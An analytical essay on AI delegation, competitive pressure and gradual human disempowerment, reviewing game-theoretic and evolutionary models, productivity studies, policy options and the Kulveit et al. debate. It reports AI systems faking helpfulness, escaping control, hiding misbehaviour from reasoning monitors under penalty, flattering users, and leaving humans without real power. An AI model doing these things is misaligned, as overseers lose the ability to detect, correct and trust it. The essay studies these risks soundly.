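Christiano replied that the user would give the AI a broad goal, closer to "make me money and keep me in control of the company" than to "start a car company". The AI can then find the subtle strategy itself. This is a good answer to the claim that aligned AI must lose, but it leaves every choice except the broadest to the AI. If people insist on understanding each plan before it goes ahead, the handicap that Dai describes comes back.

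### When checking is someone else's job

Most delegation happens outside any race between AI companies, among people who want to finish their work sooner. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) treats their choice as a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by acting selfishly but both would be better off if neither did. The selfish choice is to accept whatever the AI produces, and the responsible one is to check it when necessary.

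Hila ranks the payoffs but gives no values, so the numbers below are invented. They show what one firm gains, depending on what it and another firm do.

| | The other firm checks | The other firm delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **This firm checks** | 3 | 0 |
| **This firm delegates** | 5 | 1 |

This firm gains more by delegating, whether or not the other does. The other firm faces the same payoffs, so both delegate and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each. The temptation to delegate is stronger in a large society, because one person's checking barely affects how reliable information is overall.

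Hila also explains why people might stay in the bad outcome once they reach it. The benefit of delegating to one user is

U(n) = P(n)/C + rn.

Here n is the number of people who delegate, P is the quality of the results, C is the effort involved, and r is what each user gains when one more person works the same way. Quality eventually falls as n grows, because errors spread and people lose the ability to notice them. But U, the benefit to each user, can keep rising. For example, if n is measured as a share of all users, quality might fall steadily from 10 to 6 as everyone takes up delegation. With C = 1 and r = 5, U would then rise from 10 to 11 even though the work gets 40% worse. If r were 3, U would fall to 9, and people would have some reason to stop.

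Hila describes three states in which a society might settle, though none has to be permanent:

- **Delegation lock-in.** Careful users begin to accept AI output by default, because most others do and they cannot keep up. This may break down if errors multiply and nobody can tell good work from bad.
- **Stratified assurance.** A lasting minority goes on checking, because they want to understand the work or need to be sure of it. Groups that talk openly about how they use AI develop norms that support this minority.
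- **High-integrity provenance.** Institutions make people disclose their use of AI and record where claims came from, and enforce this with audits and penalties.

Hila thinks that people who only see how much others produce will copy them and delegate more to AI, while people who discuss what counts as responsible use will feel bound by what they agree. In a small team where everyone wants a good product, such an agreement may be enough to keep AI use responsible. Each member benefits from being open about AI use as long as the others are open too, so nobody gains by breaking the agreement.

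The paper has no data and assumes the order of the payoffs. That assumption would be wrong for a firm whose customers notice bad work and leave. The paper also describes only a single encounter. Hila recalls the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, in which a program that cooperated until its partner stopped did better over repeated rounds than one that was always selfish. Two firms that trade for years can cooperate in the same way, provided each can tell whether the other has checked its work.

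### What would survive in the long run

People in Hila's model can change their minds. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, instead model natural selection, in which habits spread because people who have them multiply faster. They ask, among other things, how many people would remain able to manage without AI.

Independence has a cost, c, which is the share of growth that independent people give up in normal times. It pays off when AI fails, which happens with probability p in each human generation. In the model, people who depend on AI leave no descendants when that happens. If a share f of a group is independent, its average growth rate is

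p × log[f(1 − c)] + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf).

This is highest at f = p/c, or at f = 1 if p/c exceeds 1. With a cost of 30% and a 3% chance of failure, selection keeps 10% of people independent. Independence works like insurance, so the group that grows fastest keeps only as many people independent as the risk justifies.

Competition may leave too few people independent to keep AI under control. Lo and Zhao assume that people's ability to restrict harmful AI systems is proportional to the share of people who are independent. In their example, at least 40% of people must be independent for helpful AI systems to grow faster than ones that serve only themselves. If AI fails once in 500 of its generations, and each generation (one round of training and use) lasts a year, the chance of at least one failure in a 25-year human generation is about 4.9%. If independence carries a 30% disadvantage, selection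 then keeps only 16% of people independent. More reliable AI makes the shortfall worse, because people have less reason to prepare for a failure. More frequent failures would keep more people independent, but hardly anyone would want them.

The same logic applies to the AI systems. A system that uses some of its resources to help people grows more slowly in normal times, but people may choose to rebuild it first after a failure. If failures hit 2% of AI generations and helping reduces growth by 10%, selection favours devoting at most 20% of AI activity to helping people. Once AI systems can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours giving no help.

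Steady rewards can change this result. If people give helpful systems enough extra resources in normal times to replace what helping uses up, selection favours systems that always help. The reward must be larger when people are bad at telling which systems deserve it. If helping uses up 10% of a system's resources, the reward has to be 12.5% when people choose correctly nine times out of ten, and 50% when they choose correctly six times out of ten.

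But choosing takes effort. If everyone benefits equally from well-behaved AI, those who evaluate it do extra work for no extra benefit, and in the model they die out. They survive only if they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough people are already doing the same. The model reproduces Hila's problem without assuming that anyone is selfish or even makes a choice.

The human side of the model isn't plausible if taken literally, because people mostly pick up habits by imitation, not from their parents' genes. The model fits firms somewhat better, because firms that fail disappear and others copy the survivors. Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. The model still gives a reason to doubt that competition alone would preserve enough human ability for people to oversee AI.

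### What happened when a firm doubled its output

Software firms are a good place to look for this pressure because AI can write code much faster than people can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

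This is evidence that people can hand over more work to AI without accepting worse results, and a rival that saw these figures would have little reason not to delegate too. But when the number of changes doubles and the same share is reversed, the number of reversals also doubles. The share counts only changes that somebody found bad enough to undo, so if hurried reviewers notice fewer problems, it could stay flat while undetected errors build up. It also doesn't measure how well the developers understood the code they approved.

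A firm that delegates heavily to AI may write almost three times as much code but gain a much smaller advantage over a careful rival. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. If most of the advantage disappears before it reaches customers, careful firms have more room to survive than the output figures suggest.

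The best test would compare firms that kept thorough human review with similar firms that cut it, and follow both for years. A study of a single firm cannot make that comparison. But management did order these developers to double their output, so the pressure on them was real whether or not the firm would have fallen behind its competitors otherwise.

### When rules remove the pressure

An agreement to pause can help even if it makes nobody better at alignment. In the race between two AI companies, the careful one had a 1/6 chance of winning with its people in control. If both companies pause for the same month and work equally hard on alignment, neither gains on the other. Whichever company wins then has a 1/2 chance of an aligned AI, so the chance that people stay in control rises from 1/6 to 1/2.

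Each company would still like to work in secret while the other waits. Hendrycks and colleagues think the same incentive would defeat a voluntary halt between countries, because armies want the abilities it would forbid and no one can verify that everyone has stopped. They also fear that officials who dread losing to a rival would accept a chance of 10% or more of losing control of AI. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

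Their alternative is deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage any rival project that aims at dominance. That might restrain a few large projects that spies and satellites can find, but it would not stop millions of firms from each delegating a few more decisions to AI every year.

Liability, which makes firms pay for the harm they cause, suits those ordinary cases better. In the invented payoffs for Hila's dilemma, a firm gains 2 by delegating if the other firm checks, and 1 if the other delegates. An expected penalty above 2 makes checking the better choice in both cases, while one below 1 leaves delegating the better choice in both. An expected penalty of 1.5 leads to a mixture in which half the firms check. If courts find only one fault in ten, the actual penalty has to be more than 20 for the expected penalty to exceed 2.

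Harsher penalties are not always better when AI systems can adapt. In one of Lo and Zhao's examples, people restrict the growth of systems they judge to be self-serving, but get 10% of those judgments wrong. Helping people slows a system's growth by 10%, faking helpfulness slows it by 15%, and escaping human control slows it by 20%. Systems that really help grow fastest only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56% of growth. Above that range, systems that fake helpfulness grow fastest, because people sometimes punish honest systems by mistake but never punish the fakes. If people made half as many mistakes, systems that really help would grow fastest under any penalty above about 11%.

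Lo and Zhao cite some evidence that AI systems respond to penalties in this way. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

Liability can add to the pressure to remove people from decisions, because it penalizes bad results and not the loss of human choice. If AI makes fewer mistakes than people, a firm that wants to avoid lawsuits should let the AI decide. For example, Waymo's record suggests that a taxi company that kept its human drivers could expect to pay more in injury claims.

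Where AI gets better results, a law to protect human choice would have to require that a person decides and has enough time to think. Those who follow such a law give up more as AI gets faster. The law removes the pressure to hand over decisions only if it covers every rival who can serve the same customers. A country can probably require this of its own courts and hospitals, because few people can go abroad for a trial or treatment. Its exporters and army face foreign rivals that its laws do not cover, so it would need an agreement that other countries accept and allow it to check.

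## What happens when institutions no longer need people

A law that keeps people in charge of decisions depends on a government with some reason to pass and enforce it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI could remove that reason. According to the paper, states, economies and cultures have served people fairly well because they needed people to run them. Once AI does the work, people could lose influence over their civilisation even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

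The argument has six claims:

1. The economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. Two things keep them in line: deliberate human acts such as voting and buying, and their dependence on human work and thought.
3. If they depend less on people, both kinds of influence weaken, and the results may drift away from what people want.
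4. Where they already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. They affect one another, so a failure in one makes failures in the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people will end up disempowered, and may not even be able to keep themselves alive.

### Two kinds of influence

People exert explicit influence on purpose, by voting, choosing what to buy, protesting or going to court. Implicit influence comes from being needed. A government that wants tax revenue has to let people study, travel and change jobs, even if none of them can vote. A ruler who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who are willing to shoot. AI that could do the jobs and the fighting would remove this influence. It would also weaken explicit influence, because a government would lose less by ignoring its voters, and people without wages would have less to spend.

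David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated their citizens well for 200 or 300 years because the states needed them. On this account, democracy spread because countries that educated their people and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies.

History only partly supports the idea that being needed gives people influence. Plantation owners depended completely on the work of enslaved people and gave them no say at all. Duvenaud's more modest claim, that "life can only get so bad when you're needed," is easier to defend. When people are needed, others have a reason to keep them alive and working, but people gain influence only if they can also strike, leave or rebel. AI could therefore remove an important protection, though that protection never guaranteed freedom.

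### Getting what can be measured

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano expected machine learning to make people much better at getting "what we can measure". Police can count reported crimes more easily than all crimes, and a company can measure its profit more easily than whether its customers are better off. A highly capable system told to reduce reported crime might discourage people from reporting it, because that is the easiest way. Christiano called the result a slow-rolling catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues' fourth claim follows the same logic.

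In the comments under the post, Christiano explains that the AI systems in this story need not kill anyone. Videos of the world would still look fine, and to see what was wrong, people would have to grasp facts beyond human comprehension. Another researcher, Carl Shulman, doubts that such a halfway state could last. He thinks people with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose almost everything.

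Christiano described what happens if AI systems do not do what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues claim that people could lose influence even if AI systems do what their developers want.

### The economy

Most people earn their share of an economy's output by working. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that income goes to whoever owns the AI. Duvenaud expects investors to stop paying for things that make people more productive, such as universities, because automation would give a better return. As people earn less, companies have less reason to make what people want.

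Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, finds this step unconvincing. He argues in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that people would still own the capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the human owners of capital. If they do earn wages, companies can quickly build chips to run more of them, so competition would push those wages down to roughly the cost of running the systems. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners would not need investment skill, because AI could invest for them.

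Kulveit replies that property is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Davidson asks why that would matter more than it does now, since people already rely on the state to protect everything they own. A defender of the paper answers that workers whose savings are stolen can still earn a living, while people who live entirely off investments have nothing to fall back on.

The defender also doubts that ordinary people could invest in the right companies, because most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. But as another participant points out, the rules that exclude these people would exclude AI systems at least as firmly. They would concentrate wealth among the humans allowed to invest, which is a different problem from machines ending up with it.

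Davidson suggests using taxes on AI to give everyone a stake, which they would have to invest, spending only the income. At a return of 5%, a stake of $400,000 would pay $20,000 a year. Giving one to each of 340 million Americans would cost $136 trillion, about four times the country's annual output, so the plan would have to wait until AI had greatly enlarged the economy. A government could still take the stakes away later, but it would have to confiscate property, which is usually harder than cutting a benefit.

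People could also legally own everything but gradually lose the use of it. An AI-run company might spend its revenue on more chips and power every year and record all of it as investment. Davidson concedes that AI systems could blur the line between spending that serves the owners and spending that serves the systems themselves, and that a tax on AI income would not capture this.

If institutions no longer need people, people's share of the economy could shrink even as they get richer. Suppose total output grows by 30% a year and the income people can spend grows by 10%. If their income starts out equal to total output, after 20 years they are almost seven times as rich but have only 3.5% of the total. This is relative disempowerment, in which people have a shrinking share of power or wealth. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer get what they need. Relative disempowerment can lead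 to absolute disempowerment if something essential is scarce. For example, people need land to grow food. If the price of land had risen as fast as total output, their income would buy only 3.5% as much land as before.

Duvenaud expects a long comfortable period of this kind, with people living in luxury apartments while the machine economy keeps doubling. The danger comes when land or energy runs short, because others might then see it as decadent to give one family an acre when the same resources could run millions of digital minds. However, Duvenaud admits to having no "slam-dunk story" for why people could not go on collecting some small rent forever. The economic argument therefore shows that people would be vulnerable, but not that they would lose everything.

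### Culture

Harmful ideas have always been limited by their need for living people to spread them. A movement that taught its members not to work or have children would tend to die out. Davidson credits Kulveit and colleagues with noticing that AI would remove this limit. AI systems could spread an idea and act on it even if every human who believed it came to harm.

But Davidson thinks people with money would still control demand. AI might produce nearly all films, news and conversation, but it would have to produce what its human customers wanted. People exploited by AI would visibly do badly and lose status, and others would copy those who were thriving.

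Kulveit answers that this treats people's wants as fixed, when culture largely creates them. Whoever produces most of the culture would influence what customers ask for. Kulveit says that Elon Musk's thinking has been influenced by anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people who live on what their posts earn. Musk is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson replies that Musk remains exceptionally productive, and that humans would own the AI systems that make culture. Kulveit's defender doubts that ownership would help much, since people already produce clickbait for money. The owners might be shareholders in a company that competes to make the most irresistible posts.

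The evidence so far does not settle this. Deezer's listeners mostly ignored a large influx of AI music, which fits Davidson's view. Persuasion experiments fit Kulveit's view better, because a single open conversation with an AI could shift people's opinions substantially, at least for a while. Neither finding covers people who grow up in a culture made mostly by AI.

### The state

A state that depends on its citizens for money and soldiers has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing to cooperate. It would no longer have to if it could tax AI companies and fight with machines instead. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares this future to countries that live on oil revenue, and says most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens live fairly well but have little power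 over their rulers, which makes these countries better examples of relative disempowerment. Norway also has a lot of oil, but it was a democracy before it found any and has remained one, so this kind of income need not disempower citizens in a country whose institutions are already strong.

The paper proposes taxing the use of AI soon, before governments lose their reason to look after people. The tax would pay for that care, but it would also make the state depend on AI companies for revenue, the dependence the paper warns about. A citizen-owned fund would avoid some of that dependence, because the money would not pass through the state's budget each year.

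Duvenaud expects politics to become harsher if everyone lives on a universal basic income. When people create their own wealth, one person's success takes little from others. If they all depend on one fixed fund, more for one group means less for another, and each has a reason to argue that the other's way of life deserves less. Governments would also face huge numbers of people with time to protest. Wiblin points out that these people would have lost political power and yet be better able to make trouble than ever. Duvenaud replies that governments would restrict people's freedom for this reason, and could do so because they no longer needed them to go to work. Duvenaud accepts that the fund would not have to be fixed, and people could campaign together for a larger one.

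People might also lose their part in government decisions without any crackdown. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes agencies whose AI systems direct resources to whatever attracts most attention. Human deliberation then seems slow and expensive, so the agencies remove it. People lose the skill to judge the decisions and can then no longer challenge them. The paper treats each step as leading to the next, but officials could keep practising that skill, or the law could require them to deliberate.

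Davidson accepts that most citizens could lose influence over the state but sees no reason why the people at the top would. A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. If their AI is aligned, it can warn them that they are about to lose control, and a group that small should be able to make a deal. They would also interact repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier.

Kulveit thinks this misunderstands how large institutions work, because the person nominally in charge often serves the institution more than it serves them. It also matters whom a government's AI obeys. An AI that served the American president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, and citizens and the rest of the state would fight that. But an AI that served the state as a whole might leave officials approving whatever it produced, with no human holding real power.

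Davidson asks why those officials would not see this coming and change the AI's goals. Civil servants also suggest a middle way, because they already serve the state without obeying one person. Legislators set their goals, ministers direct them and courts can stop them. An AI could answer to the same offices, and people would keep control as long as the officeholders could tell when to use their powers. If they could not, Kulveit's prediction would come true even with every constitutional rule still in force.

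### Whether kings lost power gradually

Kulveit uses Britain's tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, to show how an owner can lose power without losing the title. It descends from bodies that began collecting customs around the thirteenth century, when the king had a large say in the charges and could spend the proceeds. It still collects in the king's name, but he now has almost no say in what it collects or how the money is spent.

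An opponent in the same discussion objects that kings lost this power through bloodshed and the threat of more. Charles I defied Parliament and was beheaded. His son Charles II accepted new limits in return for the throne, and James II was overthrown after testing them. The American colonies broke away by force, and Louis XVI was executed in France. The opponent argues that British kings gave up most of their remaining power peacefully, at Parliament's request, only after these events. The equivalent for AI would be a violent takeover of some countries, followed by the peaceful surrender of others, which is close to the older fear of AI systems that seize power.

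The opponent is right that force, or fear of it, decided the largest transfers of power. But Parliament could threaten the king only because its supporters already had money and soldiers, much of which they had acquired gradually. AI-run institutions that supplied most of a country's wealth and weapons would be in a similar position to Parliament's supporters. Another participant adds that medieval kings had less power than they appeared to. Nobles put up with them because a king could settle disputes between lords, and had less reason to do so once kings began to gather real power. That supports Kulveit's point that rulers are safer while others find them useful.

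Duvenaud's example of the English aristocracy involves less violence. When the Industrial Revolution began, the aristocrats owned the land, had the political connections and often knew the entrepreneurs, but they mostly missed out on the wealth it created. Still, they lost ground to other people, and few aristocrats starved.

Ideas also played a part. The most gifted writers were mostly commoners, and they persuaded some kings and nobles that ordinary people should have more power. The critic of the comparison with kings thinks this is closer to what AI might do, but sees an important difference. The French court read Voltaire because few writers who flattered it were as witty, whereas AI would make witty writing easy to produce. Even if people who wanted humans to stay in charge paid for only 1% of AI-made content, that 1% could be about as entertaining as the rest, and readers could choose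 the message they preferred.

### How one loss can lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses in one area to lead to losses in others. Companies that profit from replacing people would spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising for more replacement. States could use AI to shape public opinion, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Someone who accepts all the earlier objections might instead expect people to use their strength in one area to repair losses in another. For example, voters could tax AI companies, and wealthy owners could pay for a culture that values people.

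The outcome depends on how strongly the areas affect one another. Suppose people lose 10 points of influence in each of the three areas, and each point lost in one area later takes away a fixed fraction of a point in each of the others. If that fraction is 0.2, the loss in each area levels off at 10/(1 − 2 × 0.2), or about 17 points. At 0.4 it levels off at 50. At 0.5 it never levels off, and people lose all their influence. With only two areas, the loss at 0.5 would level off at 20 points, so people can lose all influence across three areas even when they would keep some in any two alone.

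The same arithmetic applies to gains. The three areas now serve people fairly well, and Davidson asks why they would not keep helping one another do so. A defender replies that the worst danger is the idea that it is good to hand over as much power to AI as quickly as possible. That idea could spread while people were still rich, and Davidson agrees that economic competition could encourage it. Nobody has measured any of these links, so the fifth claim describes a possible collapse without showing that one is likely.

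### No human in charge, or a few

People use "gradual disempowerment" both for what Bales calls disenfranchisement, where no human steers civilisation, and for a future in which only a few people steer it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* rates human influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but the scale doesn't show how that influence is divided among people. The paper counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have no realistic way to recover.

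The argument that power would become concentrated is stronger. It depends only on the steps that Davidson accepts, in which wages disappear, owners keep their capital and states stop needing most citizens. The owners could gain power by letting markets run, without planning a coup. Tech Times UK's *AI Could Leave Humans With Less Control* (2026) reports that the historian Jill Lepore warns of a similar "artificial state", in which technology elites gain control at the expense of democracy. Even perfect alignment would not prevent this concentration of power if the AI were aligned with its owners.

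For no human to be in charge, the owners must lose control as well. Mowshowitz expects this by default, even if AI systems are aligned with their users and developers, because people will voluntarily give the systems more and more power. In Davidson's personal judgment, it is possible but about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Duvenaud's personal estimate is a 70 to 80% chance that much of what humanity values will be destroyed by 2100.

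Kulveit and Davidson disagree partly about what "aligned" means. Kulveit says gradual disempowerment remains a danger if AI does what its developer wants and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well, but would stop being one if AI did what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought. Davidson thinks even the first, weaker kind of alignment would make gradual disempowerment much less of a worry than power-seeking AI.

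In the version Davidson himself tries to make most convincing, AI is somewhat misaligned but does not seek power. About 20 companies in several rival blocs sell systems that help their users get ahead of other people but use most of what they produce for ends no human values. Anyone who refuses to use them falls behind. Customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies stop selling AI that tells them what is happening. Hundreds of officials and executives would have to agree to stop, and no country will let a rival's AI inspect its own AI closely enough to verify a deal.

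Davidson found this more persuasive than expected, but still unlikely. Like Shulman, Davidson expects people to have millions of AI researchers work on the misalignment at more than 100 times human speed. A defender of the paper answers that a solution might exist but go unused, because safe systems might perform much worse than unsafe ones. The two sides of the two-team model have the same disagreement about how much keeping people in charge hurts performance.

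In *Gradual Empowerment?*, on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen rejects this whole picture. He asks when humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be cheap, widely owned and full of checks and balances. He accepts that one person has almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but says societies rarely unite in that way. He also thinks American and Chinese AI systems are unlikely to conspire with each other.

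Retired people are good evidence for Cowen's argument, since few employers need them and their neighbours do not rob them. But they are also protected by their votes, their working children, and the workers around them who expect to retire one day. AI could weaken the last two protections for everyone at once. The process Kulveit and colleagues describe also doesn't require a conspiracy, because separate companies could each replace people for the same ordinary reasons. Cowen's point about wide ownership is a stronger objection to their argument, because if millions of people own useful AI, they have something to bargain with even when nobody needs their work.

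### What income figures can show

If people were losing economic influence, the share of national income that goes to workers would probably fall, as it has in the United States. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share (International Business Times, *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, 2026). 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026). A separate official measure of labor's share also reached a record low, 52.8%, in the second quarter (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

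The US labour share began to fall more than 20 years before ChatGPT. Michael Barr of the Federal Reserve said in a speech that the share had stayed between 60 and 65% after the Second World War and started to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In *US workers' share of GDP falls to record low*, Sunil (2026) names automation, globalisation and weaker unions as causes. AI may have added to the fall recently, but these totals cannot show by how much.

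Only part of the other 50.4% of gross domestic income went to shareholders. The rest included the earnings of the self-employed, some taxes, and an allowance for equipment wearing out. Chips lose value quickly, so when companies buy large numbers of them, that allowance grows and workers' share can fall even if owners gain nothing.

Workers' share of income does not measure their political influence. A vote counts the same whatever the voter earns, and people who lose wages may gain dividends through a pension. Bargaining power at work depends less on pay than on what would stop if the workers left. Dockers, for example, can close a port even if they receive only a small part of the value of the goods they handle. An MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles, according to EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026).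 Those companies still needed people, but the finding does not show how many they will need later or how much the supervisors decide.

Better evidence would be how much of the economy could keep running through a general strike, how often laws follow majority opinion when large companies oppose it, and how much of a government's revenue comes from people's work. By the last measure, the change that Kulveit and colleagues fear has not yet happened in the United States, where the federal government still gets most of its revenue from taxes on personal income and payrolls. The government would be in serious trouble if most Americans stopped earning.

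## Whether people would notice and reverse the loss

While a government still depends on people's taxes, they can make it change its policies if they realize in time that they need to. A loss of influence becomes permanent only if people fail to notice it, cannot agree on a response, or no longer have the means to carry one out.

People need time to notice the loss and agree to reverse it, and their ability to reverse it may shrink in the meantime. Suppose a country could run all its essential services without AI today, but loses 10 percentage points of that ability every year and cannot take back control once less than 40% is left, so it has six years to act. If its people take three years to notice and four to pass and enforce a law, they are a year too late. A yearly survey that let them notice after one year would leave them a year to spare.

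### Asking an AI for a warning

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects people to notice because they can ask AI systems. He assumes that these systems do what their individual users want and answer honestly. A shareholder or minister considering a new way of running an organisation could then ask an AI where it would lead, and would choose something else if the answer was that no human would end up in charge.

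Shareholders do not want to lose their companies and ministers do not want to lose their power, so both have a selfish reason to ask for advice, and the argument does not depend on public spirit or on cooperation between rivals. They can leave daily decisions to AI, as long as they sometimes check where things are heading and have an AI representative to look after their interests. If a few organisations still escaped human control, people elsewhere would hear about it from their own advisers and could go to court. Greenblatt accepts that some people might fall for deception, particularly if others used AI to grab power, but doubts that the most powerful people would be misled by their own organisations before seeking any advice.

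Kulveit again replies that leaders often serve their institutions, and adds that they get status and money in return and mostly don't notice the bargain. A correct warning might also be useless. An AI might tell a citizen that people are gradually losing power and that only massive government reform would stop this, then refuse to help with the reform because the law forbids it to destabilise the state.

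David Krueger, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, adds that leaders who heed such warnings may lose their positions. Those who care most about surviving the next few months may feel more powerful with every decision they hand to AI, and may beat more careful rivals. Greenblatt replies that asking for advice takes little time, even in an organisation that AI runs, and that anyone who wants power has a reason to avoid an arrangement that will leave them powerless.

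Greenblatt's reply works well for a large, visible decision, such as whether to let an AI replace a company's board, but less well for a loss that builds up from small steps. An adviser could truthfully tell each of thousands of firms that automating one more department would not put its owners at risk. The owners could ask about the combined effect, but none of them could change it alone.

The advice also has to be good, and nobody can easily check advice on this subject. Companies mostly train AI in skills that customers pay for, and predicting slow shifts in power may not be one of them. Recent models did no better than chance at judging which AI safety research was more promising, and training on users' approval can teach an assistant to agree with a minister who is confident that all is well. Mowshowitz thinks that asking a well-aligned AI how to prevent gradual disempowerment could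 work as a last resort. By then, however, people may already have done something they cannot undo. For example, a company cannot recall a model that the public has downloaded.

### Measuring the loss

People would depend less on an adviser's judgment if they could measure their own influence directly. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of disempowerment, but so far researchers have mostly measured parts of it, such as distorted beliefs in chats with Claude, models' readiness to leave decisions to the user, and workers' share of income. All three could look good in a country that could no longer manage without AI.

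A more direct measure would be how long a hospital or tax office could keep working with its AI switched off. Another would be how often officials reject an AI's recommendation, and whether they can explain why. An official who never rejects one may have an excellent AI or may have stopped evaluating its recommendations, so someone would have to include a few bad ones to find out which.

Even today, a majority of citizens cannot reliably make a company switch off a data centre, because the law protects the company. A large majority in a legislature can change the law, if its members want what their voters want. A useful measure of people's ability to reverse the loss would track whether it is harder for citizens to get such a change than in past years, instead of comparing their power with an ideal democracy.

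Mowshowitz asks what people would do if the measurements showed a problem. Measurement alone fixes nothing, but it can help people agree on what to do. Governments could decide in advance that any hospital that fails a yearly test without AI must train more staff before automating anything else. Such a rule is easier to accept before anyone knows whose hospital will fail.

### Whether people would resist

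People who notice a loss may also fight it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this resistance because they rely on technological determinism. Strong determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic and dictates how society changes. A weaker form accepts that society also influences technology, but less than technology influences society.

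Jedlička's main complaint concerns feedback. Kulveit and colleagues describe how one loss leads to another, but not how a loss might provoke a reaction that limits it. Jedlička describes several ways this could happen:

- **Reinterpretation.** People act on what they believe about a situation. A rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it and withdraw their money. In the same way, voters may turn against AI after a round of layoffs, even if bad management was the real cause.
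- **Organised resistance.** English textile workers, the Luddites, smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the workers whom AI threatens are highly skilled and may be better at organising. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI.
- **Different institutions.** The European Union regulates AI more strictly than the United States, and China's government keeps tight control of its companies. People could lose influence in one place and keep it in another.
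- **Resentment of control.** Psychologists find that people who feel a freedom slipping away often try to recover it. Some users may become attached to an AI that runs their lives, while others rebel against it.

Jedlička thinks this reaction could come before the technology does. If enough people expect AI to take over, they may stop companies from developing it or change how they do so. Jedlička calls this a "social singularity". A prediction of disempowerment could then help people prevent it.

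The criticism is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who consider revolt but expect states to contain it with AI-equipped security forces. They also count voting and protest among the ways people exert influence. The disagreement is about whether resistance gets stronger or weaker as people lose influence.

As an invented example, suppose people lose 2 points of influence a year, plus a fifth of whatever they have already lost, because each loss makes the next one easier. If resistance wins back 30% of the accumulated loss each year, the total levels off at 20 points. If it wins back only 15%, the loss grows until people have no influence left. The share won back might rise as more people are hurt and become angry. But it might instead fall when people need it most, because a strike has less force when the employer can do without the strikers.

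Jedlička's examples show that people often resist new machines, but not that resistance works. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the textile machines stayed. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of resistance were often short-lived and that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power. The examples also carry a risk of survivorship bias, drawing lessons only from cases that ended well enough for someone to study them. Societies have escaped many technological traps, but they have never faced one involving something more capable than themselves.

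Conflict could even speed up the loss, because a government that fears an uprising, or fears facing a rival country during one, has a stronger reason to hand its security to machines that will not change sides.

### Technologies that people held back

People have limited or given up several technologies that somebody wanted, some for much longer than others. They have had more success working through governments and professions than breaking machines.

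| Technology | What people did | How long it lasted | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some gene-splicing experiments | Biologists called a voluntary halt in 1974 | About seven months, until safety rules replaced it | A short delay to research |
| Civil supersonic flight over US land | The government banned it in 1973 | More than 50 years | Slower journeys |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Parliament voted in 2011 to close every reactor | The last ones closed in 2023 | More pollution from coal |
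| Battleships | Five naval powers agreed limits in 1922 | Until 1936, after Japan pulled out | Each navy gave up ships it wanted |
| Biological weapons | A treaty banning them took effect in 1975 | The Soviet Union secretly broke it from the start | Little for countries that had already given them up |

These cases refute the claim that people always build and use whatever gives them an advantage. Germany's is particularly striking because voters gave up a technology that was already supplying a good part of their electricity. But giving it up took 12 years, and Germany had other power stations. A country whose hospitals, banks and ministries all ran on AI would have a much harder time giving it up.

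The bans on gene-splicing and supersonic flight also had features that AI lacks. In 1974 only a small community of biologists could do the experiments, and most cared what the others thought. An airline cannot hide a sonic boom, and Americans lost nothing vital if another country allowed supersonic flights over its own land. The limits on battleships lasted until one power decided it would gain more by abandoning them. The ban on biological weapons had no inspections, so the Soviet Union could cheat for years with little risk.

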